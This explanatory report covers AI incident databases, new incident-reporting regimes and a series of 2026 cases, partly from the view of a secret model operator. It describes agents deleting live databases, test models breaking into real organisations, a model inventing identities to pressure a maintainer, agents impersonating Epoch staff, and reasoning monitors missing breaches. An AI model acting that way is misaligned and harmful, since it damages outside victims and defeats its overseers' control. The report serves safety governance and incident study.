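*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three databases in September 2026. It dropped OECD entries that involved no harm or in which AI played no part, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone. Even if the monitor also covered every incident in the other two, only about half of its entries would be distinct incidents.

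| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Harm that an AI system led to, with hazards listed as well | A public event that caused or could have caused harm |
| Where entries come from | Public submissions and editors' searches | Software that scans the news | Public submissions and curators |
| Who checks them | Two incident editors | Mostly software | Curators |
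| Size | Numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 | Probably more than 1,000 that AIID lacks |

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database recorded the deletion as Incident 1469. The entry contains a date, a short description, the names of those involved and links to three press reports.

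The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task involved a staging environment, a test copy separate from the live system, but it had an API token, a digital key, with broad permissions. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the cloud host Railway, along with the backups. Railway then helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

The OECD monitor's own entry for the event, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), adds that the outage lasted 30 hours and mentions "significant data loss", but leaves out the recovery. Someone who read only this entry would probably think the damage was worse than it was.

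An engineer at another company would want to know whether her own agent could do the same. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what she would have to examine. They look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors are choices in how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
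- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a misleading web page or more access than the task needs.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

The wide token at PocketOS was a contextual factor. The agent probably also made a cognitive error, but AIID's description does not show which one. It may have mistaken live storage for test storage, or it may have recognised the live storage and deleted it anyway. An engineer would fix these two problems differently, and she would need much more information to tell them apart:

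| Evidence | AIID's description | What an engineer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The agent deleted a storage volume | Every step, including the agent's reasoning before the deletion and any error messages it saw |
| Instructions | A task in the staging environment | The exact request, Cursor's standing instructions and any rules PocketOS had added |
| Tools and access | A broadly scoped token for Railway | How the agent got the token, what else it allowed, and whether Railway asked for confirmation |
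| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | The version of Cursor and the model's settings |
| Number of uses | Nothing | How many similar tasks agents had completed with the same kind of access |

Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, and the explanation need not match whatever produced the action. The logs would show whether the rules were in the agent's context when it deleted the volume.

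Full access to a model may not reveal why an incident happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial alone.

### What the databases miss

These databases usually record a failure only after a journalist has covered it. Atherton calls AIID's records "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". The records also depend on where editors look. When Atherton searched news from south-eastern Europe between February and April 2026, he found fake medical advertisements from 2024 that AIID had missed. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

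Like ASRS, the databases lack the usage figures needed to calculate a failure rate. AIID added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, but the rise may only mean that journalists covered AI more or that the editors found more old cases.

Counting incidents is difficult even apart from the missing figures. PocketOS appears in two databases, so anyone combining their totals must notice the overlap to avoid counting it twice. Sidhu and colleagues list a harder open problem, which is whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or when one model harms people through many separate deployments. AIID can record a repeat as a "variant" of an earlier incident, but editors still have to recognise it.

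Causal findings are scarce for the reasons seen in the PocketOS entry. AIID hosts several classification schemes, including one for technical causes that marks each cause as known or potential. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Researchers have used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, but a model cannot recover logs from a news story if the journalist never saw them. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

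### Do company filings fill the gaps?

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks, so their filings might supply what the press left out. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in a peer-reviewed study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took the 1,597 incidents in AIID on 27 July 2026, kept the 1,389 dated 2019 or later, and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident.

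Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings in enough detail to identify them. For three others, the company reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without adequately describing the event. For 278, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of these matched both. For the remaining 22, the filings contained nothing related. On a second review, the researchers moved one of the three legal cases into the first group, which would make it five. They also read the full filings for 40 incidents that their search had classed as undisclosed, and found no disclosures that it had missed.

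The few disclosures mostly followed large losses or legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit Cruise.

An engineer who wants to know what went wrong will rarely find out from a company's filing. This does not show that companies broke the law or told nobody, because the law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and the researchers did not search company blogs or press releases. The study also left out 243 incidents involving private companies. That matters because Allmendinger and colleagues found OpenAI, which is private, linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

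Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with more data. Of 1,901 incidents from the three databases, the companies reported 33 in their filings, or 1.7%. Their paper is a preprint. Language models did most of the classifying, but their classifications closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

### What a silent reader can use

A silent reader uses the databases but never reports to them. Many known companies are silent readers by choice, while a secret operator has to be one. The operator can still read without attracting attention, because AIID offers its whole database as a download. It can then search the data on its own computers instead of sending revealing queries to the site.

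The entries are most useful in groups. The PocketOS deletion was one of seven failures of agents or automated workflows that Atherton counted among the 109 incidents from February to April 2026. In another, an agent reportedly deleted a training site's live infrastructure, database and snapshots. A third agent reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a project's cache, and a fourth allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Readers can see the pattern without logs, since in each case an agent with permission to delete things removed far more than its job required.

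A secret operator can test its own agent for this pattern by building an isolated copy of its system with a fake live database, giving the agent a routine task and a powerful token, and counting how often it deletes the wrong thing over a few hundred attempts. This would give the operator a failure rate for its own agent, which no public database could provide. If the agent never fails in 300 attempts, the rate is below about 1% by the 3/*T* rule, at least for tasks like the ones tested.

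The same entries can prompt the operator to search its old logs for deletions outside the assigned task, including ones nobody reported because a backup prevented any harm. The operator could also give its agents access tokens with narrower permissions and keep backups where the agents cannot reach them. These precautions make sense whichever cognitive error the PocketOS agent made.

Reading incident reports helps less with failures that need technical detail to recognise. A short description is enough to warn someone about deleted files, because everybody understands deletion, but it would be much less useful for a fault that appears only with one combination of model, tools and instructions.

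### Questions a silent reader cannot ask

The AI Incident Database's contact page gives an email address for people who want to collaborate and invites programmers to report faults in its code. But its editors work from published accounts, so they could not answer most technical questions about the PocketOS incident. PocketOS, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic probably hold the missing evidence. A known Cursor customer can ask Cursor whether the customer's settings leave it exposed, but someone running a stolen copy of a model cannot realistically ask the developer.

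If a secret operator has seen its own agent make the same mistake with a narrow token, it has reason to think that the wide token was not the whole explanation, and other readers would benefit from knowing this. A known company could publish its account and submit it to the AI Incident Database (AIID), but a secret operator would reveal itself by doing so.

A secret operator might still publish a vague, anonymous article warning that agents sometimes delete live data even with limited access, much as the crew of a secret flight could report a misleading chart without mentioning the flight. AIID's editors could file the article as an "issue", their category for harms that have not yet occurred or come to light. But readers would have no way to check it, and the operator would have to leave out the details that made it worth reading.

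A secret operator that runs its agents on its own machines also misses fixes that reach others automatically. When Railway improved its safeguards, its customers gained the protection whether or not they had read about PocketOS. The secret operator has to hear of the problem, work out what Railway changed and build something similar.

### What the other readers lose

Some kinds of failure reach the press far more often than others. A fake advertisement with a celebrity's face is meant for the public, so victims, journalists and the celebrity can all see it. When an agent deletes files inside a company, only the staff who restored them may know. In the same batch of 109 incidents, Atherton counted 22 scams and consumer frauds that used synthetic media, about three times the number of agent and workflow failures.

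The true proportions could be quite different. Suppose one scam in five reaches AIID but only one agent failure in fifty. The 22 reported scams would then represent 110 actual ones, and the seven reported agent failures would represent 350. A developer who used the raw counts to decide what to test would wrongly prioritize scams over agent failures. Nobody knows what share of each type is reported, so nobody can correct the counts.

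Outsiders cannot make up for the incidents a secret operator leaves unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms become visible only when the people affected complain, and those affected by a secret system may not know AI was involved. Incidents involving covert government use or stolen models are therefore likely to be among the least visible in the record.

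Secret operators probably account for a small part of what is missing from public incident databases, because known companies also keep most of their failures to themselves. In December 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national database where American companies could report AI incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Such a database could collect the deletions and near misses that known companies now fix quietly, but it would do little to record failures that only secret operators have seen.

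## Confidential AI incident sharing and its conditions of entry

By December 2026 an AI developer could confidentially report a failure to industry groups, the European Commission, American states and several federal agencies. Some of these channels had started only that autumn, and others were still proposals. Developers that use them get much less back than nuclear utilities get from INPO. Most of the channels also require developers to identify themselves, which keeps secret operators out.

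### Sharing among companies

MITRE, the contractor that removes identifying details from airline data for ASIAS, opened a channel called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Anyone can use a web form to report an attack on an AI system or a failure of one. MITRE anonymises the reports, passes them to a group of participating organisations, and considers admitting organisations that submit reports. A secret operator might be able to submit a report, but it would have to identify itself to receive other organisations' reports.

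The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information with one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, lists what they exchange:

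- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with advanced cyberattacks.

A model that breaks out of a test on its own does not clearly fall under any item on this list. The event might reveal a vulnerability or a dangerous capability, but a member could decide that the agreement does not cover it.

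The forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event. According to the slides, sharing schemes should be designed so that they don't accidentally trigger reporting duties. Companies would presumably hesitate to tell a competitor about a fault if doing so triggered a legal deadline.

### Reporting required by law

The EU's AI Act makes reporting compulsory for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider must notify the European Commission when it has such a model, and must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to:

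- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Four kinds of event qualify:

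- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. These summaries may show developers some patterns but will come too late to warn them of anything urgent.

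New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. From then on, they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident happened or learns facts that reasonably suggest one. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, which also starts in 2027, adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

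In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. This is less surprising given the state's definitions, because a break-in that injures nobody can qualify only under the narrower categories. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

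GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. It calls for better "agent attribution", or ways to identify whose agent did something. That would help victims but also make it harder to run a model in secret.

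### Proposals from industry in August and September 2026

On 4 August more than 120 organisations in the chipmaker NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify any affected organisation and analyse the events together. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reviews would cover the model and its tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. No single company could control the findings. The alliance issued an open request for proposals to develop these draft principles.

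Software companies usually patch security flaws, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that agent failures often leave nothing to patch, because the fault lies in behaviour that varies from one run to the next. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

SAFE might also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting bad behaviour. A secret operator could run these privately on its own agents, and would probably learn more from them than from a news story about someone else's agent. The operator could not easily contribute, because SAFE expects participants to notify affected organisations.

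OpenAI set up its own channel in September, with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, a term it applies to cases such as a model acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes some of the reports released with the framework. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to obtain a browser citation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction. Anyone can read the reports, but OpenAI decides which events to publish, and other operators cannot add theirs.

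### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. The title can mislead, because a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices concern highly capable AI agents, which need not be smarter than people.

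A control incident happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the operator's organisation. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

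In a control incident, the AI system is the source. If an agent gets round a restriction during a routine job and starts deleting files outside its task, that is probably a control incident. If it tries to get round the restriction and fails, that is probably a near miss. But if the agent deletes the files because an attacker hid instructions in a web page, the agencies would not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The attack might still be a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target.

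To apply this definition, an operator has to know why the agent acted, which the public account of the PocketOS deletion did not explain. The agencies also left severity scoring for future work. Until they settle it, two developers could disagree about whether the same event was significant, so their counts would not be comparable.

After meeting any legal reporting duties, developers should voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's about control incidents and near misses. The National Law Review notes that the agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The agencies did not set up a service to send lessons back. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing as future work. People at the agency's May workshop had asked for common report formats and coordinated sharing, according to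 ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### The White House task force

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

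The force adopted its charter on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. The charter gives the force 120 days to deliver its report, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, so the report should be due around 12 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October Clayton said the force was still developing the process and considering mandatory reporting. Companies therefore had an order to report before anyone had settled what to report or how. On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards.

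In early December the force met AI companies again. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reports that the companies promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies are keeping the voluntary accord they signed in September.

### Singapore's pilot and other governments

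On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small AI incident reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries and organisations would agree on incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong cited aviation as an example. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he said most information about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use them also encounter near misses. A hospital could see a failure that never appeared in the developer's tests. The pilot was still a proposal, and Wong did not want to begin with an elaborate international body.

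In November, Australia agreed to consider requiring AI companies to report incidents by a deadline, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites *The Guardian*. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill under which the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting and is an early draft competing with several others.

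### Would a candid report be used against the company?

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. The October practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, so lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This may protect a company, but the resulting reports could leave out what other developers most need to know.

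GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. The task force took up legal protection on 12 November, but accounts differ on whom it wanted to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies after AI attacks have overwhelmed their defences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also refers to protecting critical infrastructure providers that report attacks.

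The difference matters because a bank that an agent has broken into needs protection from accusations of weak defences, while the agent's developer needs protection from accusations that it lost control. Two of the three accounts describe help for victims, so developers should probably not count on being protected. Even the broader version is only a request for government agencies to show restraint, which might not stop someone harmed by an agent from suing.

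Clayton holds developers responsible for what their products do, which is an argument against protecting them. A generous safe harbour could also let a careless company escape a penalty by filing a report. The FAA's waiver for pilots excludes accidents and crimes, and an AI version could similarly cover near misses but exclude events that seriously harmed someone.

Who receives the reports may matter as much as the terms for sharing them. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, sits on the task force, and days after the September accord his agency laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety. Companies may therefore worry about reporting to the task force, much as pilots worried about reporting to the FAA before NASA began receiving their reports instead.

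### Compared with INPO

| Channel | Who can take part | Visits from other operators | What comes back | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear utilities, with reactor makers and plant designers | Regular evaluations by teams that include other utilities' staff | Warnings, recommendations and checks on what the plant did | No legal power, but pressure from other utilities |
| MITRE | Anyone can submit, and admitted organisations receive reports | None | Anonymised reports | None |
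| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | None | Information from other members | Agreement between members |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | None | No duty to pass lessons on | Fines |
| California and New York | Developers above set thresholds; the public can also report | None | A yearly summary in California from 2027 | Fines |
| SAFE (proposed) | Organisations across the AI industry | None in the draft principles | Joint analysis, possibly tests and guidance | None |
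| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI reports, and anyone can read | None | Public accounts of selected events | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers and testers of advanced agents | Outside auditors recommended | No feedback service yet | None |
| White House task force | AI companies | Companies hire their own auditors | Not settled | Unspecified consequences |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Willing countries and organisations | None proposed | Shared lessons | None |

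The outside auditors that American companies have promised to hire are the nearest thing to INPO's visiting teams. But an auditor paid by one company may never have run a comparable model, whereas INPO's teams included people who ran reactors. INPO could also persuade its members to admit its teams more easily, because most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by letting in one another's engineers, while AI developers compete directly and guard their methods.

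Nobody has yet arranged to track an AI failure from the first report through to a check that other developers fixed the same weakness, as INPO did with Brunswick. The descriptions of these channels also include nothing about collecting the number of tasks or hours each developer's agents have run, which participants would need to calculate failure rates.

### Where a secret operator has to stop

New York's register and the EU's notification rule both require a developer to give its legal identity. Someone running stolen weights did not train the model and may have no duty to report under these laws, but also has no standing to use them as a member of the industry. A known company with an undisclosed internal model has less freedom. If it is large enough, New York will require it to summarise every three months its assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so it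 might have to reveal to the state a model it keeps from the public.

CISA's web form for cyber incidents comes closest to accepting a report from a secret operator. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that organisations can submit the form without signing in. In November 2026 CISA revised it to describe attacks in standard terms, so that its analysts can connect similar attacks on different organisations. But only someone who signs in with a work email address can track the report and follow up with CISA. A secret operator could warn CISA about a technique its AI agent had used, but might never find out whether anyone else had seen it.

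Notifying victims is harder. Under the October practices, developers should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response. A developer could anonymously email a company that a password had leaked, but a full transcript might reveal which model was responsible.

The agencies also want developers to give affected outsiders a way to contact them, but a secret operator cannot advertise one. If its agent breaks into a company's systems and its own monitoring misses the break-in, the company does not know whom to tell. The Army had a similar problem with the near misses its helicopters caused in Washington, even though everyone knew it flew there.

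Under the practices, developers should preserve the model's weights, time-stamped logs and a record of the actions that controls blocked. They should then replay the incident to confirm that their improved controls would have caught it, and have models from a different family cross-check the findings. A secret operator could do all of this without help on its own computers, using an open-weight model for the cross-check. But the logs would also prove that it had the model, so an operator that had stolen it and feared a police search would have a reason to delete them.

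An American intelligence agency that ran a model covertly might instead be able to report a failure to the NSA, which is one of the two places that take voluntary reports and whose staff routinely handle classified information. The agency could perhaps do this without the public learning of the failure, but any warning the NSA then passed to other developers could still reveal the source.

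## How one AI lab's disclosure in July 2026 led others to look

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later its competitor Anthropic began a look-back review, a search of one's own records for events like one that someone else has just reported. By the next day it had found three cases of its own, the earliest from April, that nobody at the company had known about. Anthropic was responding to a public post that a secret operator could have read just as early.

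### Nine days in July

OpenAI had been slow to notice its own incident. According to the newsletter mtslive, in *Look at Them, Dancing*, it found out about a week after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already published a long account of the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of what followed:

- On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had done in cybersecurity tests. It saw signs that some had reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day.
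- On 24 July it identified the three incidents.
- On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the security company that had built the tests. It managed to reach only two of the three organisations.
- On 30 July it published its account and urged other labs to search their own records.

### What the search covered

Anthropic tests how well a model can attack computer systems before releasing it. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve secret information. Anthropic switches off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them.

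Anthropic first collected the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, a run being one attempt by a model at one exercise. There were 141,006. It then had AI agents search the transcripts for cases in which a model had actually got out. Six runs had led to a break-in at a real organisation, and they made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained login details and access to a database of live records.
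- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 then broke into.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

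Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test machines were in fact online, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the access unintentional, but explains that some tests need the internet to be realistic. That may be why the two companies made different assumptions about access.

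Anthropic found a different failure from the one it was looking for. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. Some press coverage blurred this difference. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, described an escape, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that there had not been one. An operator that relied on the headlines might have looked for escapes and never checked whether its own test machines were online.

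### Why nobody had noticed

Nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests began or watched the logs while the tests ran. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could both have read the transcripts more thoroughly.

Irregular explains why the logs are difficult to review. Models left the test environment in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because the tests involve hacking, ordinary monitoring tools flag legitimate steps along with the rest. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It had checked the fictional company's name, but the check missed the real website, which was obscure.

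The models often described the real systems as part of the simulation, which made the problem harder to see. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

The victims did not raise the alarm either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins.

### A fourth incident, and a different explanation

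In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic (2026) reported this on 9 September, bringing the total to seven runs.

By then it had repeated the search on about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained simple traces of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

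Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had written that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made this evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own in the original run continued in most replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

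Someone who read only the July post could have disconnected the test machines and concluded that the models themselves were fine. The September post gives two more reasons to worry, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

### The same partner at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular tests models for several labs. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that Irregular and another outside tester had found its models going beyond the limits of their tests. OpenAI's text, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), describes the same two mistakes: an unintended internet connection and a fictional name that matched a real site.

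Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. Of these disclosures, this came closest to a members-only warning, and Irregular could give it only because it knew whose models it had tested. CyberScoop dates OpenAI's incident to 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. If that date is right, the faulty test was still running after Anthropic's notice, but 29 July may instead be the day OpenAI heard about the incident. Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's post appeared on 30 July.

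Meta followed on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Meta did not name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report in The Information that it was Muse Spark 1.1. It is unclear how Meta learned of the break-in, but Irregular is the most likely source, since it was reviewing its logs and knew which customers had used the test.

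Irregular says the disclosures after 30 July all concern the issue that Anthropic had reported and are not materially separate incidents. It traces the issue to a single scenario. That explanation fits the mistaken company name well, but Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its three July incidents, so the faulty internet connection must have affected more than one scenario.

### Who found the other cases

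More cases emerged over the following months, some of them unconnected with Irregular. One involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They came to light in different ways:

| Case | Made public in 2026 | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 21 July | Probably the victim, which had reported the attack first |
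| Anthropic's first three incidents | 30 July | OpenAI's public report |
| AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 4 August | AISI's own security staff |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's test | 4 August | The testing partner |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | 5 August | Probably the testing partner |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Early September | A news agency, though OpenAI already knew |
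| Anthropic's fourth incident | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR |
| Attempts on a Canadian government website | 28 September | Outside researchers |
| A false tip to Philadelphia police | 9 October | Unclear |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website | November | The victim and the tester, separately |

Only the second case clearly began with another lab's report. Other labs may also have searched after reading OpenAI's post, but a lab that finds nothing has little reason to announce the search.

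The Canadian attempts dated from May and June. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found them but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false police tip on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam.

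On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published reviews of the July tests, in which Mythos 5 had submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

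The Epoch case also began with a test, in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task to see how they would behave. It told them to find the official answers to nonexistent maths problems in a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website. Epoch noticed and set up a way for the agents to write to its staff. It received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it reread its transcripts, and warned Epoch the next morning.

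The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that nobody accessed private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

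### One run in 23,500

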